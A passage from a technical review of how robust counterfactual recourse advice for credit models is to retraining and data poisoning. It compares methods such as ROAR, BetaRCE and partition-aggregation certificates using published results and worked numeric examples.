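The counterfactual that requires the smallest change sits on the decision boundary, so any rise in the threshold invalidates it. A plausible counterfactual usually lies further inside the approved region, among real borrowers. Models that fit the data about equally well tend to agree more where there are more training records. A counterfactual near many repaid loans should therefore depend less on the exact position of one model's boundary.

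Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, tested this on two credit data sets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC (records of home equity credit). They fitted linear models and random forests with similar error rates, generated advice for one model, and counted how often the others accepted it. Two of their generators looked for small changes. The third used a neural network trained to produce realistic records, and its advice transferred best in every comparison except from a random forest to linear models on HELOC, where it did slightly worse.

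One of their applicants, who had made three payments 30 to 59 days late and four payments more than 90 days late, shows why. Ustun and colleagues' generator recommended reducing the first number to two, but also *adding* two payments 60 to 89 days late. That worked for one particular model, but it makes little sense as advice. The data-supported generator recommended having no late payments at all, which would help with almost any credit model. That is a much bigger change, and data-supported advice required larger changes on both data sets.

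Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, also found plausible counterfactuals more stable than the closest ones. They kept the model fixed, slightly altered the person's features, and measured how far the counterfactual moved. Using plausible counterfactuals reduced the median movement from 10.16 to 1.87 for one model on a wine data set, but only from 24.04 to 22.48 on breast cancer data. The result suggests that similar people get similar advice, but it provides no direct evidence that the advice survives a new boundary.

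Tests that did retrain the model gave less encouraging results. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained 50 new networks from different random starting weights and counted how much of the old advice still led to approval. The table compares the closest counterfactual, the nearest approved record, and their own method, which starts from the closest counterfactual and moves it until the model's scores are high and steady at all the points around it.

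| Data set | Lowest cost: cost, still valid | Nearest record: cost, still valid | High, steady scores: cost, still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0.40, 39% | 1.91, 51% | 1.02, 98% |
| German Credit | 1.42, 59% | 7.05, 95% | 4.81, 98% |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 0.21, 75% | 0.39, 71% | 1.11, 100% |

On both credit data sets, the search for high, steady scores gave advice that required smaller changes than moving to the nearest record, and the advice stayed valid more often. On the fetal heart data, the nearest record did worse than the counterfactual that required the smallest change. Sending people to a real record is therefore a demanding and unreliable way to keep advice valid.

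FACE was the hardest generator to poison, but it was not especially robust to retraining. Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change*, retrained neural networks on random resamples of the data. On HELOC, 72% of FACE's counterfactuals stayed valid, compared with 78% of DiCE's. On a diabetes data set, the figures were 69% and 89%. FACE's counterfactuals lay closer to training records than DiCE's, but in credit data the decision boundary can run through a dense region.

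Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, try to fix this by combining plausibility with agreement between models. They train 40 models on resampled data, average the models' predicted probabilities for each training record, and look for dense regions where that average is high. This seems a better target than density alone, but all 40 models would learn from the same poisoned records.

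### Why needing more poison is weak evidence

Artelt and colleagues suggested that plausibility might explain why it took more poisoned data to affect FACE and prototype-guided search than the other generators, but their results do not rule out other explanations.

A high starting cost can hide the effect of a moved boundary. In the earlier example with four past borrowers, a planted default raised the lowest possible cost by 50% but left the cost of nearest-sample advice unchanged, which happened only because that advice already cost twice the minimum before the attack.

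The same is true in general, because a plausibility requirement only removes options. For any model $M$,

$$\min_{\substack{x' \text{ valid for } M \\ x' \text{ plausible}}} c(x, x') \;\ge\; \min_{x' \text{ valid for } M} c(x, x')$$

Pawelczyk and colleagues make this point about a fixed model, and it also holds for a poisoned one. A plausible generator can reduce the measured inflation, but it can't bring an applicant's cost below the lowest cost under the poisoned model. Real searches are inexact, so a plausible generator can still find a lower-cost counterfactual than a poor search for the closest one. On HELOC, Stępka and colleagues found that the cost of FACE's counterfactuals was 29% lower than that of DiCE's.

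Costs rose more for prototype-guided search than for DiCE in eight of the nine combinations of model and data set, though with twice as much poison. Without the starting costs, it is impossible to tell which generator had the larger percentage increase.

Artelt and colleagues also used an attack suited to generators that stay close to the boundary. An attacker who knows that the lender uses FACE could instead target the region of approved borrowers. Suppose FACE has two routes for an applicant. One leads to an approved record 2 units away through a sparse region, where each unit counts three times, for a path length of 6. The other leads to an approved record 4 units away through an even sparser region. If the attacker adds repaid loans along the second route, each unit there may count only once, for a path length of 4. FACE then picks the second route, and the applicant has to move 4 units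 instead of 2.

This attack can work without moving the boundary. It also uses repaid loans, which people can create by borrowing small amounts and paying them back, and which a screen for suspicious defaults would ignore. Nobody seems to have tested it, but it would make sense for any lender that uses FACE to add it to its exposure test.

### Advice for the worst nearby model

Min-max recourse treats a possible change of model as part of the problem. It looks for the cheapest change that stays valid for every model within a set distance of the current one:

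$$\min_{x'} \; c(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad M_\theta(x') = \text{approve} \;\; \text{for all } \theta \text{ with } \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert_p \le \alpha$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the current model's parameters, $\alpha$ is the largest change considered, and $p$ determines how to measure that change. The $L^1$ norm adds up the absolute changes in all the parameters, $L^2$ is straight-line distance, and $L^\infty$ counts only the largest single change.

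For a linear model with score $w^\top x' + b$, where only the weights can change, the worst allowed change lowers the score by $\alpha \lVert x' \rVert_q$, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The advice therefore has to satisfy

$$w^\top x' + b \;\ge\; \alpha \lVert x' \rVert_q$$

The lender that approves applicants with a total of at least 5 has weights of 1 for income and savings, and $b = -5$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the applicant at (2, 2) would get this advice:

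| Measure of change | Worst model | Total to reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change allowed | the current one | 5 | 1 |
| $L^1$ | one weight falls to 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.26 |
| $L^2$ | both weights fall to about 0.93 | 5.38 | 1.38 |
| $L^\infty$ | both weights fall to 0.9 | 5.56 | 1.56 |

Suppose poison later lowers both weights to about 0.91, which raises the threshold to 5.5. Only the $L^\infty$ advice would still meet it. The others require smaller changes because they guard against fewer models.

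*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* introduced the first method of this kind, called ROAR. It replaces the strict requirement with a penalty:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \ell\big(M_{\theta_0 + \delta}(x'),\, 1\big) + \lambda\, c(x, x')$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of allowed parameter changes, $\ell$ is a loss that grows as the model moves away from approval, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on cost. In each round, ROAR finds the parameter change that does the most harm to the current advice, then adjusts the advice to counter it. The method works directly on linear models. For a neural network, it first uses a tool called LIME to fit a linear model to the network's predictions near the applicant.

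The experiments allowed parameter changes of up to 0.1 on standardised features. Each experiment used one model fitted to the original data and another fitted to a shifted version. The shifted versions were German Credit with its coding errors corrected, small business loans from a different period, and student records from a different school. The table shows the results for logistic regression, with Ustun and colleagues' generator for comparison.

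| Shift | Ustun and colleagues: cost | Valid after the shift | ROAR: cost | Valid after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, corrected | 0.85 | 53% | 3.13 | 94% |
| Small business loans, different period | 1.50 | 16% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Students, different school | 5.29 | 43% | 10.88 | 67% |

ROAR kept much more advice valid, at between two and nearly four times the cost. With a neural network, 97% of its advice stayed valid after the shift on both the business loans and the student records. On German Credit, though, only 78% was valid for the *current* network, and 72% after the shift. Stępka and colleagues got much worse results for ROAR on neural networks, even after tuning it. On the diabetes data, 42% of its advice stayed valid after retraining on resampled data, at a cost of 10.9, compared with 89% at a cost of 1.0 for DiCE. A linear approximation fitted around the applicant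 can be badly wrong where the advice leads, which may explain these failures.

Some of ROAR's cost comes from its search rather than from the problem. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds the exact optimum for linear models and for models such as logistic regression that pass a linear score through an increasing function. Under the $L^1$ norm, the worst-case model differs from the original in a single weight, by the full $\alpha$. With $d$ features there are only $2d$ such models, because each weight can move up or down. The algorithm solves a separate problem for each and keeps the best answer.

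Kyaw and colleagues tested their algorithm on German Credit and on 1,159 small business loans from California. They compared methods by "price", which adds the worst-case loss to $\lambda$ times the cost of recourse. For logistic regression under the $L^1$ norm, ROAR's price was at least 21% higher than the optimum, and 26 times as high in the most extreme setting. On the business loans, their algorithm could also make all its advice valid against the worst allowed model, which ROAR never did. With neural networks, their algorithm again had the lowest price, but it could not keep all its advice valid against the worst model.

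They state the result for every finite $p$ of at least 1, but the argument only works for $p = 1$. Under the $L^2$ norm, changing one weight by 0.1 lowers the score of an applicant at (3, 3) by 0.3, while splitting the same distance equally between both weights lowers it by about 0.42. An algorithm that checks only single-weight changes would miss this worse model. Their main experiments use $L^1$, so the problem doesn't affect them, but a lender shouldn't rely on the guarantee for other finite values of $p$.

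Distance between parameters is also an awkward way to describe poisoning, because poisoning changes the model through retraining. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested eight generators on four data sets against the same eight types of model change. Small random changes to a network's parameters altered 0.95% of its predictions on average, while retraining on resampled data altered 4.9%. On breast cancer data, 94% of the advice from one generator designed for small parameter changes stayed valid under such changes, but only 11% stayed valid when the network was retrained from new starting weights.

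### Checking advice against retrained models

Stępka and colleagues let the user define a space of admissible models rather than relying on parameter distances. This space could contain every model produced by resampling the data, changing the random seed or altering the network's size. Their method, BetaRCE, aims to generate counterfactuals for which a random model from this space gives the desired outcome with probability at least $\delta$.

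BetaRCE trains $k$ models from the space in advance. Another generator supplies a first counterfactual, and BetaRCE counts how many of the $k$ models accept it. If $m$ of them do, the estimate of the true acceptance rate follows a Beta distribution:

$$\hat\delta \sim \text{Beta}(0.5 + m,\; 0.5 + k - m)$$

The counterfactual passes if this distribution puts enough probability above $\delta$. If it fails, BetaRCE samples points in a growing sphere around it until one passes and the current model also accepts it.

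The comparison of BetaRCE with other generators used 32 models and required 95% confidence. For $\delta = 0.9$, all 32 models must accept the advice, because if only 31 do, the lower limit on the acceptance rate is about 0.88. Compared with the generator that supplied its starting points, BetaRCE raised validity after retraining on resampled data from 85% to 94% on the diabetes data, but its recommended changes were 19% larger. On HELOC, validity rose from 79% to 88%, slightly below the 90% target, and the recommended changes were 62% larger.

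In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests, BetaRCE kept more than 91% of its advice valid under every type of change on every data set. RobX, which moves advice towards a training record where the model's scores are high and steady, never fell below 99.4%. A stricter setting of RobX raised the average distance between the original record and the advice on HELOC from 0.96 to 1.37 without making the advice noticeably more robust, so a lender that chooses a stricter setting may ask applicants for larger changes with little benefit.

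One of their changes randomly flipped the labels of 1%, 5% or 10% of the training records. This is the closest these experiments come to poisoning, but random flips push the boundary in different directions in different places, and some cancel out. An attacker would choose flips that all push the boundary the same way, or that all affect one person.

The probabilistic guarantee from Hamman and colleagues assumes that a new model's score at any point equals the old model's *on average*. Poison designed to make recourse harder breaks this assumption because it pushes scores down. Hamman and colleagues also prove that, for any model and any counterfactual, someone can construct a nearly identical model that rejects that counterfactual. They change the model directly in their proof, but an attacker might achieve something similar by poisoning the training data, as Alparslan did for single predictions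 with mislabelled copies.

A lender could adapt BetaRCE by adding the poisoned models from its exposure test to the admissible space. Advice that leads to approval under all of these models would at least withstand the attacks the lender has thought of. The probability $\delta$ would mean little, because an attacker doesn't choose attacks at random. Nobody has tested this adaptation.

### When the current model is already poisoned

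All these methods start from the current model. If poison has already moved its boundary, they protect advice that is too expensive from the start. Let $c(M)$ be the lowest cost of valid advice under model $M$, and $c_{\text{rob}}(M)$ the cost of robust advice. Robust advice has to be valid for $M$ itself as well as for other models, so $c_{\text{rob}}(M)$ is never lower than $c(M)$. Compared with the lowest cost on clean data, an applicant who gets robust advice from a poisoned model pays this much extra:

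$$c_{\text{rob}}(M_{\text{pois}}) - c(M_{\text{clean}}) = \underbrace{c(M_{\text{pois}}) - c(M_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{cost inflation}} + \underbrace{c_{\text{rob}}(M_{\text{pois}}) - c(M_{\text{pois}})}_{\text{price of robustness}}$$

The generator has no influence on the first term, and the second can't be negative.

For the applicant at (2, 2), the lowest cost on clean data is 1. Poison that lowers both weights to 0.91 and raises the required total to 5.5 adds 0.5 to that cost. With the $L^\infty$ measure and $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst nearby model has weights of about 0.81, so the robust advice is to reach a total of 6.18. This adds another 0.68, for a total cost of 2.18. On clean data the defence adds only 0.56, because a change of 0.1 is a smaller share of a weight of 1 than of a weight of 0.91.

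Checking advice against retrained models has the same problem if those models learn from the poisoned records. It may even give the attacker another way to distort the advice, because when all 32 models must accept it, the strictest model determines how much the applicant has to change. Suppose a few planted records raise the threshold to 7 in three of the 32 models, while the model the lender actually uses stays at 5. The lender would then tell the applicant at (2, 2) to raise the total by 3, to 7, although raising it by 1, to 5, would get the loan. Those three models would not change the result of a majority vote among the 32. This attack, too, is untested, but a lender can look for it by comparing the robust advice with the advice that requires the smallest change, before and after adding poison.

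### When the extra cost is worth paying

Robust advice makes the most sense when the current model is probably clean but may change before the applicant returns. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that the threshold rises from 5 to 5.5 in that time. Without a margin, the applicant at (2, 2) pays 1 and, with probability $q$, is refused and has to find another 0.5. Let $B$ be the burden of that refusal and the delay, in the same units as the cost. With a margin of 0.5, the applicant always pays 1.5. The margin is worth paying for if

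$$1 + q\,(0.5 + B) > 1.5, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \frac{0.5}{0.5 + B}$$

If a refusal is as bad as 2 extra points of effort, the margin is worth adding once $q$ exceeds 20%. It would never be worth adding if the applicant could add the missing 0.5 and get the loan the same day, because then $B = 0$.

$q$ covers every reason for the threshold to rise within six months, including ordinary retraining, so it could reach 20% even though few lenders would put the chance of a successful poisoning attack that high. In the experiments with ROAR, data shifts invalidated between 47% and 84% of the advice from Ustun and colleagues' generator. A lender whose model changes that much already has a good reason to add a margin, which also gives some protection against later poisoning. If the model barely changes between refits, a margin would require every applicant to make larger changes to guard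 against a rare event.

A margin also helps if poisoned records have *lowered* the current model's threshold to 4.5, because an applicant who aims for 5.1 will still get the loan after the lender removes those records.

The exposure test can suggest how large the margin should be. If the largest attack the lender considers realistic raises the threshold by 0.2, most of a 0.6 margin is unnecessary. If it raises the threshold by 2, a margin large enough to cover it would make approval unattainable for many people, and the lender would do better to focus on keeping poisoned data out of the training set.

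The same margin is hardest on applicants already close to the threshold, such as the one at (2.4, 2.4), who needs only 0.2 more today. That applicant may be able to reapply next week, before the model changes. The lender could therefore give both the total that would be enough today and a higher one that would probably still be enough in six months.

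## Certifying recourse against a bounded number of poisoned records

A robust generator protects advice against a range of models that the lender has chosen, but that range isn't derived from a number of poisoned records. A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every attack within a stated budget, such as a maximum number of poisoned records. For example, a lender might prove that if at most five of its training records are false, a model trained on clean data would accept a given piece of advice.

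For a tiny data set, the lender can find such a proof by trying every possibility. Suppose it has records of five past loans, with defaults at totals of 3, 4 and 5.5 and repaid loans at 6 and 7. It sets the threshold halfway between the highest default and the lowest repaid loan, at 5.75. It suspects that one of the five records was planted but doesn't know which. Leaving out the loan at 5.5 gives a threshold of 5, leaving out the one at 6 gives 6.25, and leaving out any other changes nothing. An applicant with a total of 4 now needs an increase of 1.75. Without the planted record, the required increase must lie between 1 and 2.25, so the attack has inflated it by at most 75%. Advice to reach 6.25 is valid whichever record is false.

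The lender worked out which models the clean data could have produced, then what each of them would require of the applicant. In general, let $\Theta$ be a set of models that is certain to contain the clean one, and let $c(M)$ be the lowest cost of recourse under model $M$. Then

$$\min_{M \in \Theta} c(M) \;\le\; c(M_{\text{clean}}) \;\le\; \max_{M \in \Theta} c(M)$$

A full certificate therefore needs two links, one from the poisoning budget to $\Theta$ and one from $\Theta$ to the validity and cost of recourse. Trying every possibility soon becomes infeasible, because with 1,100 records, of which 100 may be planted, there are about $10^{144}$ sets of records to leave out. Researchers have found shortcuts for each link, but most cover only one.

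The first link also has to hold in reverse, because the lender's data may already be poisoned. If an attacker inserted records, the guarantee has to cover deletions, since deleting the right records would restore the clean data. If the attacker deleted records, it has to cover adding back records the lender no longer has. Most researchers start from clean data and ask how an attacker could change it, so a lender can't always use a published guarantee as it stands.

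### Voting among models that share no records

Partition aggregation is a majority vote among models that share no training records, like the five-model ensemble described earlier. Levine and Feizi turned this into a certificate for neural networks in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). They assign records to parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a record's contents into a number. The rule must use only the record itself, so that adding or removing one record can't move others to different parts. They also make training deterministic by sorting the records in each part and fixing the random seeds. Inserting or deleting one record then changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

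Let $T$ be the number of models, which should be odd to avoid ties, and let $a(x')$ be the number that approve someone with features $x'$. An attacker who inserts or deletes $k$ records can switch at most $k$ votes, so the approval is safe if

$$a(x') - k > \frac{T}{2}$$

The same inequality also works in reverse, so a lender that counts votes on poisoned data can use it to conclude that the clean ensemble would approve $x'$. This guarantee holds for the particular ensemble the lender has trained, whereas the privacy bound limits an average over random noise in training.

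Editing a record counts as one deletion and one insertion, so it uses two units of the budget. Levine and Feizi avoid this for relabelling by ignoring the label when they assign records to parts. In that version, each model can also learn from the features of all the records, because only the labels are suspect. A lender could make each edit count only once by assigning records using a hash of a customer identifier that the attacker can't change. A running count wouldn't work as the identifier, because one planted record would change the number of every later one.

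How much this certifies depends on how well a model can learn from a small part of the data. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions, or about 0.8% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 photographs, the figure was nine, or 0.02%. The version for relabelling covered over 600 changed labels on MNIST and over 300 on CIFAR-10.

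Later work reuses each record in several models so that every model has more data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) does this while still limiting how many votes each record can change, and reports larger certified budgets. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if even the best learner needs $n$ clean records to get a prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned records among $N$. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation with the best learner is within a constant factor of the limit, so there may be little room for further improvement.

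### Bounding every model that training could reach

Partition aggregation treats its models as black boxes. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a single model and bounds all the weights that an attack could give it. Training usually improves the weights in steps, each following the average gradient of a batch of records. The method replaces every weight with an interval. At each step, it finds how large and how small each record's gradient could be, given the current intervals, and how far $n$ bad records could shift the average. The resulting intervals contain every set of weights that any allowed attack could produce.

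The calculation depends on the kind of access. For removal, the largest possible average comes from leaving out the $n$ records with the smallest gradients. For replacement, a new record could have a gradient of any size, so the training itself has to clip each gradient to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. For one weight and a batch of $b$ records, the average can then be at most

$$\frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{top } b-n} g_i \;+\; n\kappa\right)$$

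where the sum runs over the $b-n$ largest upper limits $g_i$ on the records' gradients.

Suppose a lender trains for 50 steps on all 1,000 of its records at once, with a step size of 0.1 and $\kappa = 1$, and suspects that an attacker replaced ten of them. Replacing a record changes its clipped gradient by at most 2, so the ten replacements can directly shift each weight by at most $0.1 \times 10 \times 2 / 1{,}000 = 0.002$ per step. Over 50 steps, that adds up to 0.1 in either direction. The intervals will usually be wider than this, because each later gradient depends on weights that may already be off. The method also assumes the worst case for each weight separately, although a single attack is unlikely to produce the worst case for all of them.

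This looseness can be severe on small data sets. With 128 artificial points, a ten-parameter model and one flipped label, the intervals had a combined width of 340 and took two seconds to compute, while exact optimisation gave a width of 15 but took 54 minutes. Larger batches reduce the looseness. Sosnin and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network that detects abnormal retinal scans, using batches of 6,000 images. It took at least 600 wrong labels per batch, or 10%, to bring the certified accuracy down to the network's accuracy before retraining. That is a high tolerance, but only the last layer could change and all the features were trustworthy.

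On MNIST, partition aggregation certified more label flips than Abstract Gradient Training in every comparison, but it needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds. A lender worried about planted loans has to cover removal in order to undo insertions, so the most useful finding for the lender is that removal gave tighter intervals than any other kind of access. The guarantee assumes fixed starting weights and a fixed order of records, so the "clean model" is the one the same training run would have produced without the planted records.

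A mixed-integer program can remove the looseness entirely. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) formulates the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. A binary variable for each record marks whether the attacker changed it, and the budget limits how many records can be changed. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and the solver also keeps a proven limit on how much harm an attack could do. The certificate is exact when the most harmful attack found reaches that limit.

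The tests used only linear models with 80 to 320 training records and gave the solver an hour for each problem. On 100 artificial points, the solver proved the exact worst case for up to five flipped labels. For larger budgets, its limit was still valid but not exact. Looser methods certified nothing in these settings. The solver maximised prediction or training error, but a lender could instead minimise the model's score at the point an applicant is advised to reach. This would give an exact certificate for one piece of advice, though on a far smaller data set than most lenders use.

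### Counting the labels that an attacker must change

Exact certificates are much easier to compute if the attacker can change only labels. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, use the fact that an extremely wide neural network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new point with every training record. They show that with strong enough regularisation, all the records get equal weight, whatever their labels. The prediction is then the sign of a sum in which each record contributes its label, 1 or −1, multiplied by its similarity to the new point. Relabelling can't change the similarities, so the best attack is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current prediction until the sum changes sign.

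For instance, an advised point might have similarities of 3, 3, 3 and 2 to four repaid loans and 1 to a default, for a signed sum of 10. Relabelling one of the loans with a similarity of 3 lowers the sum to 4, and relabelling another lowers it to −2. The approval therefore survives any single label change but not every pair of changes.

The same calculation improves partition aggregation. Levine and Feizi must assume that one bad label can flip a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute how many label flips each model needs, then find the smallest total that changes the majority vote. In one test on CIFAR-10, they certified predictions against a median of 219 label changes with ten parts, but only 173 with 1,000 parts. With another type of model and no partitioning, they could certify some predictions against 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the data. So splitting data into tiny parts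 is not always the best way to resist relabelling. But their certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks and would not cover planted loans.

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) look for the fewest training labels an attacker must change to get a chosen decision about one point. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for linear models, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They therefore calculate lower and upper bounds on the number of labels. For the lower bound, they split the data into small groups, solve each exactly and add up the answers. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the point with the wanted label, train a model and count the original records that it misclassifies.

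On a set of 11,200 loan records, the average lower limit was 111 labels and the average upper limit was 3,548, or nearly a third of the data. A lender can't treat the lower limit as a certificate for a model trained in the ordinary way, because the definition requires a linear model that fits every label after the attack, and real models leave some records misclassified. If ten honest borrowers defaulted for reasons that no linear model can capture, the number of labels the attacker must change under this definition is at least ten for every applicant, even one so close to the boundary that a single changed label would flip the decision.

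### From a range of models to the cost of advice

The second link is finding advice that works for every model in a given set. Min-max methods such as ROAR have the same aim, but their search for the worst model can miss it. An interval check can prove that the advice works. It lets every parameter vary within its interval, carries the intervals through the model and finds the lowest possible score at the advised point. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) describes a method that accepts a counterfactual if this score is still on the approving side, and that searches only within a plausible region.

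The lender that approves totals of at least 5 uses the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $b = -5$. If each of these three numbers may move by 0.1, the strictest model has weights of 0.9 and an offset of −5.1. It requires a total of at least $5.1/0.9 \approx 5.67$, so the smallest certified increase for the applicant at (2, 2) is about 1.67 instead of 1. The most lenient model has weights of 1.1 and an offset of −4.9, and requires a total of at least about 4.45.

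| Possible movement of each parameter | Total that could be enough | Total that must be enough | Range of the clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 4.71 | 5.32 | 0.71 to 1.32 |
| 0.1 | 4.45 | 5.67 | 0.45 to 1.67 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 6.5 | 0 to 2.5 |

In the last row, the lender can no longer be sure that the clean model would refuse this applicant. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) addresses this by calling a counterfactual *strictly* robust only if the models in the range also agree on the original decision. For a linear model, the check is exact. For a deeper network, the intervals may include scores that no actual model gives, so the check may reject a counterfactual that is robust, although any it passes is proven robust.

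The table also shows how the links could fit together, since Abstract Gradient Training produces the parameter intervals that an interval check needs as input. In the example with ten replaced records, the calculated movement was 0.1 before counting any knock-on effects. Even with this optimistic figure, the clean cost could be anywhere between 0.45 and 1.67.

A lender can train the model to make interval checks easier to pass. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (Meyer, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriTraCER, which trains a classifier and a counterfactual generator together. Its loss functions reward accurate predictions and valid counterfactuals close to the original record, and penalise the worst score any nearby model could give the counterfactual.

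The choice of model matters because equally accurate models can differ in how close the nearest robust counterfactual is, and in whether one exists. In one of their examples, a person is at (4, 1) and each model parameter may change by up to 2. With a score of $x_1 - x_2 - 2$, the nearest robust counterfactual is (0, 0). Changing the offset to −2.5 brings it closer, to (0, 0.5), while changing it to −1.5 leaves no robust counterfactual. A generator that takes the model as fixed can't make these adjustments.

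Using VeriTraCER, Meyer and colleagues certified 70% of counterfactuals on home equity credit records, 81% on Taiwanese credit card records and 97% on records of online students. They describe the rate as "typically over 90%", which fits only the student data. For the same allowed parameter changes, ROAR's certification rate was 0% on all three data sets. On the home equity data, VeriTraCER's counterfactuals were about three times as far from the original records as ROAR's. Most of that distance seems to come from training the generator together with the model. Across five data sets, adding the robustness penalty to this joint training changed the average distance by between a 7% decrease and a 32% increase.

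The certificate has two gaps against poisoning. Meyer and colleagues chose the allowed parameter changes themselves rather than deriving them from the number of poisoned records. They also leave out every model that would change the original decision, which makes the bounds tighter. But an attacker could try to produce one of those models, which would approve an applicant as they are and refuse them once they have followed the advice.

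### Joining the links by voting

Nobody seems to have published a certificate that bounds the cost of recourse for a given poisoning budget. The one below follows from Levine and Feizi's theorem but has not been tested.

Suppose the lender uses partition aggregation and offers recourse for the ensemble as a whole. Approval takes $m = (T+1)/2$ votes. If at most $k$ inserted or deleted records separate the lender's data from the clean data, the clean ensemble's vote at any point differs from the current one by at most $k$. A point with at least $m + k$ approving votes now must therefore have the clean ensemble's approval, and a point with fewer than $m - k$ can't have it. This brackets the clean cost for an applicant at $x$:

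$$\min_{x' :\, a(x') \ge m-k} c(x, x') \;\le\; c_{\text{clean}}(x) \;\le\; \min_{x' :\, a(x') \ge m+k} c(x, x')$$

The left side is the cost of reaching the nearest point that the clean ensemble *could* approve, and the right side is the cost of reaching the nearest point that it *must* approve.

The five models from earlier have thresholds of 4.8, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The current ensemble approves totals of 5 or more, so the applicant at (2, 2) must raise their total by 1.

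| False records | Total that could be enough | Total that must be enough | Range of the clean cost | Largest possible cost inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 11% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 25% |
| 3 | any | none | no limits | no limit |

If at most two records are false, the lender can tell the applicant that a total of 5 is enough today and that 5.2 would still be enough after any false records are removed. It can also prove that poisoning has raised this applicant's recourse cost by at most 25%. Robust advice alone couldn't show that, because it doesn't bound how much less the clean model would have required. With three false records, the attacker could control the majority, so the certificate guarantees nothing.

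The method works with any type of model, including random forests, as long as training is deterministic. It can also check advice from any generator, since the number of votes at a suggested point doesn't depend on how the generator found it. Any point with $m + k$ votes gives a valid upper limit for the bracket, even if the search missed a nearer one. The lower limit is harder to compute because it requires proof that no nearer point has $m - k$ votes, which an ordinary approximate search can't provide.

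This analysis compares the current ensemble with a clean ensemble. Even without poisoning, models trained on small parts of the data may require applicants to change more than one model trained on all of it would, and the bracket doesn't include this difference.

### How many parts a 10% attack requires

Even if all the models agree, the number of parts $T$ must be at least $2k + 1$ for a budget of $k$ poisoned records.

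| False records covered | Fewest parts | Records per part, from 1,100 | Records per part, from 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 220 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 11 | 100 | about 91,000 |
| 20 | 41 | about 27 | about 24,000 |
| 100 | 201 | about 5 | about 5,000 |

Artelt and colleagues needed about 10% poisoned records to significantly increase the changes that recourse requires, using the generators that were easiest to attack. For a lender with 1,000 honest records, that is 100 planted records. Covering all 100 requires splitting the data into at least 201 parts of about five records each, while a split into five parts covers at most two planted records.

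Models trained on five loans are useless for this purpose. If a fifth of the records are defaults, about a third of the parts will contain no default, and roughly 66 of the 201 models will approve everyone. With $k = 100$, a single vote for approval is enough to make approval possible, so the lower limit on every applicant's clean cost is zero. Certified advice would need all 201 votes. There is also about a 6% chance that some part contains only defaults, in which case its model would refuse everyone and no advice could be certified.

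With $s$ records in each part, the certificate covers a poisoned share of less than $1/(2s)$, whatever the size of the data set. If a credit model needs 1,000 records to be useful, that share is below 0.05%. For a lender with a million loans, that still allows up to 499 false records, probably more than someone could plant by recruiting borrowers to default. The certificate is therefore realistic for large lenders facing small attacks, but it can't cover the attacks for which there is evidence of a large effect on recourse.

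A lender that knows where its records came from can do better by assigning them to parts by supplier instead of by hash. Suppose five debt collectors each supply the records for one model, and the thresholds are the same as before. A corrupt collector can then change only one vote, however many reports it falsifies. Advice to reach 5.1 has four votes, so it stays valid even if every record from one collector is false. This too is untested. Collectors handle different kinds of borrowers, so their models may disagree more than models trained on random parts, which would widen the bracket. An attacker who can place records with several collectors could also change more than one vote.

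### Advice that survives the removal of any few records

The closest published method comes from research on privacy law. Under the European Union's data protection rules, people can ask a company to delete their data, and refitting the model afterwards may invalidate advice that others have received. Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right...*, look for the smallest change that stays valid after the removal of *any* $k$ training records. A lender needs the same guarantee if an attacker has inserted $k$ records.

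To avoid refitting the model for every combination, they estimate how removing a set $R$ of records would change the score at an advised point:

$$f_{\text{after}}(x') \approx f(x') + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in R} \beta(x')^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

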